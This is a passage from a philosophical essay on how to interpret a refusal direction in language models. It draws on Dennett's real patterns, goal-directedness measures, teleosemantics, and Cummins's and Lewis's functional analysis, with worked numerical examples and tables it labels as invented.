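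McAllister also thinks that Dennett's original criterion fails. We can describe any data set as any pattern plus a remainder, so we can find infinitely many patterns in it. In his view, predictive success doesn't narrow them down, because every pattern also appears in the next data set with some level of noise, and any cut-off for noise would be arbitrary. Compression doesn't either, because we could change the causes of the noise so that a pattern with no cause in the world compressed the data better than a pattern with one. He concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

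The first step in McAllister's argument proves less than it seems to. Describing most arbitrary patterns and the remainder takes more bits than listing the data, so those patterns do not meet Dennett's criterion. His point about noise is more serious. If nearly all the harmful prompts in a test mention weapons, "refuses if and only if the prompt mentions weapons" may compress the outcomes just as well as "refuses if and only if the prompt is harmful." A researcher can test which rule fits better by adding harmful prompts that don't mention weapons and harmless prompts that do. McAllister could reply that this only changes our estimate of how noisy each rule is. That is true, but those estimates matter to people who want to predict what a model will do next.

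Millhouse (2021) instead proposes judging a pattern by how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having it. If the system clearly has the pattern, a short program is enough. Once we have r, a very short program can read refusal off the activations by multiplying two vectors and comparing the result with a threshold. A large network trained for the same task might do most of the computation itself. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* warns that overly expressive interpretability methods can find structure that isn't there.

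### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the intentional stance into a calculation. They compare two ways of explaining a sequence of actions. A device follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs, whereas an agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. If both explanations start out equally likely, then by Bayes' rule

P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

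M_g is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all candidate agents, and M_d is the same average for devices. In the most general version, simpler goals and devices get more weight.

A falling stone is easier to predict as a device than as something with a goal, because the goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For the policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights, even though the network reacts to each position without searching ahead.

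Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its own last move and to what was directly in front of it, while an agent's goal could be any one of the balloons. The table gives the description length of each path in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
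| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Along the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

On the path to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation is over 900 times as probable as the other explanation, a difference of almost 7 nats.

The answer depends on which agents and devices the observer considers. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Describing it as an agent with a single fixed goal took 92.1 nats, which was worse than the 64.5 for a device, but describing it as an agent that could change its goal took only 30.3. Devices with a map and a memory might also have done better. If we allow every computer program as a device, one of them interprets agent descriptions, so describing any agent as a device takes only a fixed number of extra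 nats. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the probability subjective.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett but produce a score instead of a verdict. They begin with a utility function U, which assigns a value to each outcome. For every level of success at U, they find the policy that reaches this level while otherwise behaving as randomly as possible. They then check how much better the best-fitting of these policies predicts the system's decisions than chance does:

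MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ_D ( log π_maxent(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, and π is the system's actual policy. Each D is a decision, Pa_D is what directly influences it, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. E_π is the average over the system's actual behavior, and the maximum is over the policies π_maxent, which are as random as possible.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, each with probability one half, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The policies to compare it with go towards the cheese with probability

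e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β measures how strongly the policy favours cheese. The best fit is β = log 2, which gives 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. For chance it is log ½ = −0.69, so the score is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative.

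This is closely related to the calculation for refusals. A score of 0.19 nats is about 0.28 bits, which is what a rule that is wrong 20% of the time saves on each yes-or-no outcome. But the score measures improvement over chance, not over the best reflex. A mouse that turned mechanically towards the smell of cheese would score the full 0.69 nats, just like one that would find another route if its path were blocked. A high score is therefore weak evidence of a goal in the sense that separates a chess program from a thermostat.

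When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search for the utility function that gives the highest score. They tested this on a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the region from one square to four, the score for the true goal fell, because reaching an easier goal is less impressive. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest squares of the region, so its goal appeared to be reaching only those squares.

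A bad choice of outcomes can make the score meaningless. If the set of utility functions is flexible enough, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. On this measure, a list of refusals cannot show that a model has the goal of refusing, because showing that would require a setting where the model's words have further effects.

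Behavioural experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal, according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). This would require the agent to maximise utility perfectly, even in new environments, and the experimenter to observe everything and design those environments freely. These conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

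### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Its first example is a mouse that wants cheese, in a grid from which the cheese has been removed. No move is now better than another, so looking for cheese and wandering at random look the same. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that the goal-directedness score is zero whenever a system's decisions cannot affect the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that zero is then also the highest possible score, so it does not show that the mouse lacks the goal.

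They are right, but MacDermott and colleagues already accept that a low score may only reflect a lack of evidence. A mouse still wants cheese after someone takes it away, just as a glass is still fragile when nobody strikes it. We can test whether the mouse wants cheese by putting the cheese back and watching whether the mouse goes after it.

Their second objection is about how specifically to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or a full stomach. Each description can be made more specific by adding a condition, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to decide where to stop. Two utility functions that agree on every outcome in the test will always get the same score. Changing the environment, for example by offering a different cheese, can separate some of them, but there will always be further distinctions that no test has covered.

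We should therefore attribute goals only as precisely as the tests allow. This doesn't make the attribution arbitrary, because two observers who agree on the environment, the outcomes and the candidate goals will calculate the same score. The choice of those three things depends on the observer, as Rajcic and Søgaard say, but Dennett had already accepted that kind of dependence.

The third objection, which applies to methods that look inside a network, is that different systems can realise the same goal in very different ways, and even a single system may contain several algorithms for pursuing it. This is a serious problem for training one goal detector for all networks. It matters less for a claim about one direction in one model, but Joad and colleagues found eleven directions that all increased refusals, which suggests that the problem can arise there too.

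### Reading tasks off raw weights

Rajcic and Søgaard support the third objection with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, then tested whether probes could identify the task from a network's raw weights. Both linear and non-linear probes did no better than chance once there were enough networks for a reliable result. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

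There is another explanation if the networks had hidden units, which lie between the input and the output. For example, a linear network with one input x and two hidden units might have incoming weights 2 and 5 and outgoing weights 3 and −1, so that its output is 3·2x − 1·5x = x. Swapping the two units changes the list of weights from (2, 5, 3, −1) to (5, 2, −1, 3), but the output is still x. The output also stays the same if we double the first unit's incoming weight and halve its outgoing weight, which gives (4, 5, 1.5, −1). With ten hidden units, there are over 3.6 million possible orders. Nothing makes networks that start from different random weights end up with the same order, so the third number on the list may play different roles in different networks.

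This is especially bad for a linear probe, which multiplies each weight by a fixed number and adds up the results. Reversing the signs of all a hidden unit's weights also leaves a linear network's output unchanged. If the random starting weights are positive as often as negative, the hidden units' trained weights will be too, whichever task the network learned. Their averages will then be close to zero for both tasks, leaving the probe no difference between averages to use.

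A non-linear probe could in principle have succeeded, but only by learning to multiply each unit's incoming weight by its outgoing weight and add the products, which gives 2·3 + 5·(−1) = 1 for the first list and the same total for the other two. It would have had to learn this from at most 1,000 examples, and Rajcic and Søgaard describe no step that would help, such as matching up the units of different networks. If they had multiplied the weights out first, even a linear probe could probably have told the tasks apart, as long as the tasks needed different class boundaries. This explanation fails if the networks had no hidden units, because the weights would then give the boundary directly. In that case, chance performance would suggest that the tasks needed much the same boundary.

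The experiment therefore doesn't show that the information was missing from the weights. Dennett points out that if we grouped the dots of his bar code in fours and rewrote them as hexadecimal digits, the pattern would still be there, but the result would look random to us. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers a more promising way to compare networks. It defines when two interpretations are equivalent and proves that similarity between the networks' representations can be informative about this equivalence.

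### What this supports for a component

Suppose a researcher has varied the prompts, tried other directions, and found that mentioning r makes the description of the model's behaviour much shorter. By Dennett's criterion, r is then part of a real pattern. The criterion also supports the causal claim about r, because Dennett holds that anyone who finds such a predictive pattern has found a causal power, which we can test by varying one thing at a time. For example, a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window draws more people in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what it means to passers-by makes more difference than changing its typeface.

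The role claim needs evidence other than compression. Mentioning the fuse improves our predictions about a radio too, though making music is not the fuse's job. The number of bits saved is the same whether r's function is to produce refusals or r affects them only as a side effect. Compression is slightly more useful for the content claim, because it can show whether r tracks harm or refusal on prompts that are harmful but not refused, or refused but not harmful. But the description "activation along r is high" predicts just as well as "r represents harm" and is no longer than it.

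Dennett would allow the agent-level claim that the whole model refuses if treating it as refusing is the best way to predict what it does, whatever its components are like. The evidence for that claim may not involve r, so it cannot show that r realises the refusal.

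## Functions fixed by training history

Noses help people breathe and they hold up glasses, but only the first is a function of the nose. Many philosophers explain the difference by history. We have noses because they helped our ancestors breathe, not because they hold up glasses. If the same idea works for neural networks, a component's function is the effect that explains why training kept it. The refusal direction r would then have the function of producing refusals only if training kept it because it produced refusals.

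### Proper functions

A thing's proper function is an effect that explains in this way why the thing exists. The philosopher Karen Neander gave an influential definition in 1991, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes it. Roughly, an organ's proper function is whatever earlier organs of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so caused natural selection to favour the genes for that organ.

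Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that defining functions by their history does three things we want. It separates functions from lucky accidents. It explains why a trait exists, as when biologists say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. It also allows for malfunction, since a broken arm still has functions that it cannot perform. If a component's function were whatever it does now, a refusal component that stopped working after a bad update would have a different function and so would not count as broken.

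Functions can also change. Penguins' flippers evolved from wings, but flying is no longer their function, so some philosophers count only recent selection when assigning functions. Similarly, a component might first help a network predict the word "sorry", and fine-tuning might then keep it because it makes the model decline requests.

### How function fixes content

Teleosemantics is the view that what a state represents depends on functions of this kind. One of its main attractions is that it allows for error. Suppose instead that a state represented whatever caused it. If Joan took a small fox for a cat, her state would represent "a cat or a small fox", because a fox caused it, and she would have made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

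In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) argue that correlations found in neural networks face the same problem. They cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlations. A successful probe is therefore weaker evidence of content in a larger network, unless the researcher corrects for this.

In Ruth Millikan's version of teleosemantics, a representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and the consumer's needs help determine what it represents. A beaver that senses danger splashes its tail on the water, and nearby beavers dive. Diving at a splash helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the splash represents danger at that place and time. A beaver that splashes at a falling branch makes an error. Splashes still represent danger even if most are false alarms, as long as enough past splashes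 warned of real danger.

For r, the producer would be the layers that write along r, and the consumer would be the later layers that turn this activation into a refusal. To find r's content, we would ask what was true of the requests on which the later layers' response lowered the loss, the number that training is designed to reduce. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) objects that teleosemantics presupposes this kind of organised use, and so can explain what an existing representation is about but not how representation begins. When training starts, the weights are random and no later layer responds usefully to r, so on Millikan's theory r has no content yet. It can acquire content only as the two groups of layers adapt to each other.

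According to David Papineau, a desire's content is the effect for which selection or learning favoured it, and a belief's content is the condition that guarantees that actions based on it succeed. If I go to the fridge because I want food, I believe that there is food in the fridge, since that is the condition that makes my trip succeed. This account is hard to apply to a component of a chat model, because we would first need to know what the model desires. Papineau has since proposed a more general account for simpler systems, with producers and consumers much like Millikan's.

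Neander puts more weight on the producer. In her theory, a sensory state represents whatever the system has the function of responding to by producing that state. Selection can only favour a sensitivity that the system has, so she reaches different conclusions from Millikan.

### Shea's task functions

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, developed a version that is easier to apply to networks, because it covers learning and does not require a clean division into producers and consumers. In his account, an output F is a task function of a system if

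(a) the system produces F robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, and

(b) either a stabilising process explains why the system produces F, or someone designed the system to produce it.

The stabilising processes in Shea's account are natural selection, learning from feedback and, in organisms only, contributing to the organism's own survival. A component represents a condition if the correlation between them explains how the system performs its task functions, without depending on a further correlation between that condition and something else. Shea also allows a set of components to represent by mirroring relations in the world, as a map does.

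He illustrates this with a machine that moves along a line with a power source at position 10. One register, p, tracks the machine's position, and another, g, holds the number 10. The machine moves according to g − p and stops when the difference is zero. If a fault adds 3 to p, the machine stops at position 7, where p reads 10, and fails to recharge because p misrepresents where it is. Stopping there counts as a failure only because reaching position 10 recharged the machine in the past, and that history fixed the value of g.

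### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Almost all neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Take a simplified model that refuses with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−wa))

where a is a component's activation and w is the weight that connects it to refusing. On a request that the model should refuse, the loss is L = −log P, and one step of training changes w as follows:

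w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where ∂L/∂w = −(1 − P)a

The number η sets the step size. Suppose w starts at 0 and a and η are both 1. Then P is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The step raises w to 0.5, which raises P to 0.62 and lowers the loss to 0.47. The value of w is now 0.5 because a higher w makes refusal more likely. This explanation has the same form as the one about zebras and flies.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) accordingly treats training as a form of artificial selection, but notes that mutations are random whereas training moves the weights towards a lower loss. The example shows another difference. Evolution could favour zebras' stripes only after some stripes had deterred flies, whereas the component had no effect on refusals while w was 0, so the first training step depended only on the effect that a larger w would have.

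A strict defender of proper functions could therefore deny that the first step gives the component a function. This objection weakens as training continues. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so w stays high only while the resulting refusals lower the loss enough to counteract the shrinking. Shea's account also doesn't require random variation. It includes learning in which near misses bring a system closer to its target, and he mentions that correlations can develop while a system is being tuned, as happens in artificial networks.

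Another objection is that training copies nothing. Garson answers that copying isn't essential, because a thing can also acquire a function by outlasting its rivals. If a kitten grows up with one eye covered, most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye. This doesn't happen if both eyes are covered, so disuse alone cannot explain the change, and the connections from the two eyes must compete. On Garson's view, the connections that survive acquire the function of doing whatever caused the brain to keep them.

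It is unclear whether anything in a network competes. Garson requires competition, or at least mutual influence, because otherwise hard rocks that outlast soft ones on a beach would have the function of being hard. He also denies that new functions arise merely because connections between neurons grow stronger when the neurons are active together. Training might seem similar, since it usually deletes no weights.

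However, components that affect the same output influence each other's training. If the example has a second component, so that P depends on w₁a₁ + w₂a₂, the step for w₂ is proportional to (1 − P)a₂. With both activations at 1 and both weights at 0, w₂ rises by 0.5. If w₁ has already reached 3, then P is 0.95 and w₂ rises by only 0.05. When one component learns to produce refusals early, the others therefore get updates about a tenth as large, which weight decay may then cancel.

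Garson measures how far a group counts as a population by the share of possible pairs whose members affect each other's chances of lasting. In a pile of ten rocks, this is true of 18 of the 45 possible pairs, which gives a score of 0.4, whereas nerve connections competing for the same muscle fibre score nearly 1. Components that are active on the same refusals should also score highly, but all the network's components taken together may not, so the result depends on which components the researcher groups together. Critics have called the appeal to populations arbitrary, and Garson revised the notion in reply in *Functions and Populations* (2024).

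On Millikan's account, new things can derive their functions from the mechanism that produced them, without any competition. Roloff contrasts this approach with Garson's in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*. The function of a training algorithm is to lower the loss, so each component's function would be to help lower it. That is too general to be useful, because it applies equally to components for refusal, deference and grammar. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* has the same difficulty, since it defines the function of a configuration of weights by its role in minimising the loss. A role claim about r has to name the particular effect through which r lowered the loss.

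### Selected effects and by-products

Suppose that r makes refusals more likely and also makes the model's tone more formal. Either effect could be the one that training favoured. For a small step, the change in the loss is approximately

ΔL ≈ Σᵢ (∂L/∂θᵢ) Δθᵢ

where θᵢ are the individual weights and Δθᵢ are the changes to them. Researchers who have saved the weights often enough during training can add up the terms for the weights that write along r or read from it. They can also do this separately for different training examples and different words in the replies. If nearly all of the reduction comes from words that decline a request, and almost none from formal wording elsewhere, then formality is probably a by-product. The division is only approximate, especially where two weights lower the loss together and neither does much alone.

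What counts as success also depends on the stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training of the language model. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) applies Shea's account to both stages. Pretraining stabilises the production of likely text, even when it is false, while human feedback stabilises appropriate answers because they are appropriate.

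Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and few people hear about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" succeeds if its task is to predict what people write, but fails if its task is to give correct answers. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that later training can give a model functions that involve the world, which pretraining alone does not seem to do. By this reasoning, a component that predicts refusals in other people's dialogues has the function of predicting text, and only later training could give it the function of refusing.

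The reward model, not a person, scores the answers during this training. If it gives high scores to any answer with an apology, training will stabilise apologising, even if the people who made the comparisons cared only about harm. The developers may still have designed the model being trained to refuse harmful requests, and Shea accepts that design and learning can give a system conflicting task functions. Someone who wants to know what learning stabilised should therefore examine the reward model's scores as well as the developers' instructions to the people who made the comparisons.

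### Flies, small dark things and alarming words

Certain cells in a frog's eye fire when something small, dark and moving passes by, and the frog shoots out its tongue. It usually catches a fly this way, but it will also snap at a pellet moved on the end of a wire. The philosopher Jerry Fodor imagined a case in which all the flies around the frog were small dark things and all the small dark things were flies. Snapping at flies would then have been exactly as useful as snapping at small dark things, so he concluded that natural selection could not determine which of them the cells represent.

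Millikan says the cells in the frog's prey-catching system represent frog food, because the system succeeded only when food was there. Shea says they represent a fly or a flying nutritious object. The prey's darkness never kept a frog alive, so it does not explain why the behaviour lasted, even if every dark thing was also nutritious. Neander replies that the frog's eyes cannot detect nutrition, so selection cannot have favoured them for responding to it. In her view, the cells represent something small, dark and moving.

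The same disagreement arises for a component that responds to alarming words, a case that later experiments on refusal examine in real models. Suppose developers train a model on 5,000 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones. Words such as "bomb" or "kill" appear in 4,900 of the harmful requests and 100 of the harmless ones, for example a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. People judge whether each request is harmful, and training rewards the model for refusing exactly the harmful ones. The model develops a component that responds to alarming words, apart from random errors on 5% of requests, and the model refuses whenever the component is active.

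| Theory | What the frog's cells represent | What the component represents | The component's activity on the frozen-program question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food | A harmful request | An error |
| Shea | A fly or flying nutritious object | A harmful request | An error |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | Alarming words | Correct |

Shea proposes a test that helps to choose between such contents. We strengthen each correlation in turn and see which change most improves the system's performance on its task. The model initially treats 93.2% of the requests correctly. This rises to 98% if we remove the random errors, so that the component tracks alarming words perfectly, and to 100% if we make it track harm perfectly, so harm is the better candidate.

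But the result depends on the task. If a keyword filter had supplied the labels, the model would start at 95%. Tracking words perfectly would bring it to 100%, while tracking harm would bring it only to 98%, so Shea's test would favour the words.

Suppose we remove the 200 mixed requests, so that harm and alarming words always occur together in the training examples. The human judges and the keyword filter then produce identical labels. If two networks start with the same weights and see the examples in the same order, their weights will match at every step, even if one is trained on the judges' labels and the other on the filter's. On Shea's account, their components can still represent different things, because harm explains the judges' labels and alarming words explain the filter's.

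This is harder to accept for a network than for the frog. A fly's nutrition physically affects the frog that eats it, whereas the harmfulness of a request affects the weights only through the label. A critic can fairly object that this difference between the networks will never affect what they do. A defender of Shea can reply that we also use content to distinguish mistakes from successes, and that refusing to answer the frozen-program question is a mistake only if the model's job was to refuse harmful requests.

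Both sides have a point, and developers need both kinds of information. A developer who builds a monitor on the component needs to know that it responds to alarming words, whatever the purpose of the training was. Calling some of those responses false alarms also requires knowing that the component's function was to detect harm. Shea's account even allows for a component that gives false alarms most of the time. Training may favour such a component if refusing a harmless request has minor consequences and answering a harmful one has serious ones.

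Shea denies that the frog's cells represent "something that promotes fitness", because that only restates that the behaviour succeeded and does not explain why. The same objection rules out "a request whose refusal earns a reward" as the content of a network component. But "harmful", "illegal" and "against the provider's rules" might all remain candidates if they coincided during training. Shea accepts some indeterminacy in simple systems, and it seems reasonable to accept it in a single component too.

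### Swampman and the untrained copy

Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, talks like Davidson and fools his friends. But Swampman has no evolutionary or personal history, so on standard teleosemantic theories his parts have no functions and his brain states represent nothing. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) calls this kind of result arguably bad, but still borrows from teleosemantics for the limited purpose of explaining how a state of an AI system can attribute a property to an object.

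The equivalent for networks is one whose weights come from a random number generator but happen to match those of a trained chat model exactly. A downloaded copy of the model is different because its weights come from the model's training. The random network gives the same replies as the trained one, and ablating r reduces its refusals by the same amount, so the causal claim about r is true of both. On a purely historical account, the role and content claims can be true only of the trained network.

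Millikan and Neander accept that Swampman has no thoughts. They think we can be wrong about whether he does, just as people who didn't know that water is H₂O could be wrong about whether some other liquid was water. Papineau replies that teleosemantics is a theory of what representation is in the actual world, so a merely possible creature does not refute it. A random copy of a trained model is not a practical concern, because with seven billion 16-bit weights the probability of a match is one in 2 to the power of 112 billion. But people do edit weights by hand. If a researcher adds a component to make a model refuse, the component gets its function from design, not from training.

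Shea argues that history matters to function. He imagines two swamp machines, Catcher and Misser, formed by chance. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, and Misser just as reliably deflects them with the edge of its hand. Nothing about Misser when it first appears makes it a bad catcher rather than a good misser. By the same reasoning, a randomly produced network that answers harmful requests and refuses harmless ones is not malfunctioning, however dangerous it may be.

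Shea softens the result by pointing out that a swamp creature would soon acquire functions by learning from its surroundings. Landau and Keren think this makes his theory more suitable for language models than theories that rely on evolution alone. The random copy cannot acquire functions this way if its weights stay fixed, because it then learns nothing. It might still acquire one if a company tested many networks and kept this one because it refuses harmful requests. On Garson's view, such selection among whole networks could give the copy the function of refusing, provided that the networks really competed for a place.

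If a part's function depends on its training history, researchers can't establish that function by studying the finished weights alone. Those who rely only on interventions need a different notion of function, based on what a part currently contributes to the system.

### Evidence from training

The most direct evidence about a component's history comes from checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save during training. Researchers can use them to find out whether r existed before the model learned to refuse, when later layers began to respond to r, and which examples changed the relevant weights. If r and its effects were in place before the model was trained on any examples of refusal, then learning to refuse cannot explain how r arose, though it might explain why later training kept r.

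Retraining on altered data can separate causes that coincided in the original run. Researchers could go back to a checkpoint from before the component appeared and continue training with many more mixed requests, such as harmful ones in mild language. In one run, the labels would depend on harm, and in another on alarming words. If the component follows harm in the first run and words in the second, training can shape it either way. This does not show which of the two shaped the original component, because each new network has its own history. Repeating the original training without one kind of example would provide better evidence. If the component still appears when all the refusals are removed, they were not needed to produce it.

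Interventions can add to this evidence once we know what counts as success. Williams proposes a test for whether a model uses the real relation between countries and capitals or only statistics about which words occur together. The two can differ for countries like Australia, which texts may mention more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra. Researchers would change the activations to match either the real relation or the word statistics more closely and see which change improves performance more.

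Chen and colleagues ran part of such a test in 2023. They found directions in two language models that tracked the latitude and longitude of cities. When they moved the activations away from a city's true coordinates, the models became much worse at naming its country. Moving them closer to the true coordinates helped only slightly. Williams points out that Chen and colleagues did not test the rival explanation from word statistics. They also scored the answers by whether they were true, but the models had only been pretrained, so they should have scored the answers by how probable they were as text. Researchers could test the component that responds to alarming words in the same way. They would change its activation to follow either harm or alarming words more closely, then score the model's replies by whatever its training had rewarded.

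## Functional roles within a larger system

*Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) defines a part's function as its contribution to a capacity of the system that contains it, whatever the part's history. We can therefore ask what function a network's component has even if we have only the finished weights and no record of training. On this definition, activation along r has the same function in a trained chat model as in a network that got identical weights by chance.

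### Contributing to a capacity

One of Cummins's examples is an assembly line. We explain how the line can make a product by listing the simpler task at each station and the order of the stations. A worker on the line does many things, but their function there is the task that we mention in this explanation. Slightly simplified, the definition reads:

A part's function in a system is relative to an analysis of something the system can do. The part's function is to do a given thing if and only if it can do that thing in the system and the analysis adequately explains the system's capacity partly by appeal to the part's capacity to do it.

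For refusal, s is the model and ψ is refusing harmful requests. In one possible analysis, early layers detect that a request is harmful, an attention head copies this information to the position where the reply begins, and later layers make openings such as "Sure" less likely. If the head writes along r, then relative to this analysis, the function of activation along r is to carry the information from the early layers to the later ones.

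Cummins denied that a thing's function normally explains why it is there. He imagined a stone that fell onto a mosaic when a building collapsed and that local people have used as a sundial ever since. It functions as a sundial, but that isn't why it landed there. He thought organs were similar, because mutations arise regardless of their usefulness and natural selection only removes the failures. This argument is weaker for networks, because gradient descent changes each weight according to its effect on the loss. A component can therefore have both a proper function and a role in Cummins's sense, and the two may differ.

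A part can have a function without being necessary. Either kidney could clean the blood alone, but that is still the function of each. Similarly, if a model still refuses requests after researchers ablate one component, another may have taken over a function that the first normally performs.

### Defining a state by its causes and effects

To test whether a component has the job of producing refusals, we need to know what that job involves. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) built on an idea of the philosopher Frank Ramsey and described how to define a state by its typical causes and effects.

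Lewis illustrates it with a detective who tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. Y set a time bomb in the attic at 11:17, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The guests have never heard these names before, but the story gives each one a meaning. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum.

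If T[t] is a theory that introduces new terms t, we can replace the terms with variables to get its Ramsey sentence:

∃x T[x]

This means that some things fit the theory. Lewis then defines t as the only things that fit it. He treats our common-sense beliefs about the mind as a theory of this kind, which leads to the following argument:

1. Mental state M is whatever occupies causal role R.
2. Neural state N occupies causal role R.
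3. Therefore M is N.

The first premise comes from the meaning of a word and the second from research, so the conclusion needs no further assumption. A researcher could similarly argue that activation along r is the state of refusing. But Lewis thinks that either all mental terms refer to something or none do, and the ordinary word "refuse" is tied to words such as "understand" and "want". A definition that covers only a component's role leaves out those connections, so showing that a component meets it would support a role claim but not yet an agent-level claim.

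### Clauses for refusal

Following Lewis's method, we could say that a state x of a network is its refusal state if

1. signs that a request is disallowed typically cause x,
2. x typically makes the model less likely to comply,
3. x typically makes the model more likely to explain why it is declining, and
4. context, such as a system prompt that permits the request, can override x.

Here x is a state such as high activation along r. It isn't r itself, which is the same vector whatever the prompt.

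As worded, clause 1 includes a component that responds only to alarming words, because such words are signs that a request is disallowed. To exclude it, we would have to write "disallowed requests, however the user words them" and test the component on harmful requests in mild language. Clause 4 also holds whether permission prevents x from arising or x arises and later layers don't use it. Researchers can distinguish these cases by measuring x when the model complies with a request that the system prompt permits.

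Suppose an earlier state, h, registers that a request is harmful and causes x. Then h may also satisfy all four clauses, since it makes compliance less likely by causing x. We can distinguish the two states by defining them together, as the detective's story does with X, Y and Z, and adding that h causes x, that x doesn't cause h, and that h affects compliance only through x.

### Judging a partial fit

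Few real components will fit such a definition perfectly, but Lewis allows for imperfect fits. If Y really went to the attic at 11:37, the detective's story is false as told. Its names still refer to the people who fit it best, as long as they fit it well enough and nobody else fits it equally well. For common-sense psychology, Lewis suggests that a set of states need only satisfy most of our beliefs about the mind.

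With four clauses, "most" means at least three. The table gives invented results for three components of a model.

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active on disallowed requests | 92% | 90% | 50% |
| Active on permitted requests | 4% | 6% | 48% |
| Disallowed requests refused, before and after ablation | 95%, 12% | 95%, 94% | 95%, 93% |
| Replies that give a reason for declining, before and after ablation | 80%, 10% | 80%, 15% | 80%, 79% |
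| Active on disallowed requests when the system prompt permits them | 15% | 20% | 50% |

Component A fits every clause. B fits all but clause 2, so a simple count would also make it a refusal state, but it seems only to add explanations to refusals that happen anyway. We should therefore make some clauses mandatory, as Lewis considers doing for beliefs about introspection. A sensible rule for refusal would require clauses 1 and 2 and at least one of the others. C fails all four clauses, even if adding a large multiple of it would make the model refuse.

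It also matters whether several things fit a name equally well. Lewis compares such a name to "the moon of Mars", which names nothing because Mars has two moons. If the eleven directions that Joad and colleagues found all fit the clauses equally well, "the refusal direction" names nothing either. However, their steering results are mainly evidence about clause 2, and one direction might fit the other clauses better than the rest do.

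Lewis gives no threshold for "near enough", and says that near-realisation is "hard to analyze, but easy to understand". Researchers would do better to publish the result for each clause than to publish only an overall verdict.

### Does everything have a function?

A common objection to Cummins is that his definition gives things too many functions. In an example he discusses himself, every part of the circulatory system makes a sound, and the heart's beat gives the combined noise its rhythm. The heart's capacity to thump partly explains the system's capacity to make a throbbing noise, so making noise seems to be a function of the heart. Neural networks provide many more examples, since almost any component probably has some effect on how many commas a model writes.

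Cummins replied that such an analysis explains little. An analysis is more interesting if the parts' capacities are simpler than the system's and different in type, and if the parts are organised in a complex way. Explaining a noise by smaller noises does badly on all three criteria, while explaining how a machine solves logic problems by its capacity to store ones and zeros does well. An analysis of refusal would be useful if it appealed to components that only match words, copy information and adjust probabilities, but not if it appealed to a component that refuses. Cummins accepted that the difference between useful and useless analyses is one of degree.

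In *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, Craver (2001) considers these features only symptoms of a good analysis. He holds that the parts must form a mechanism, and that a full account of a part's role must say what it interacts with, where and when. He contrasts the circulatory system with a glass of gin. Stirring the gin or swapping one portion for another doesn't change its volume, but swapping the heart with a kidney would disrupt circulation.

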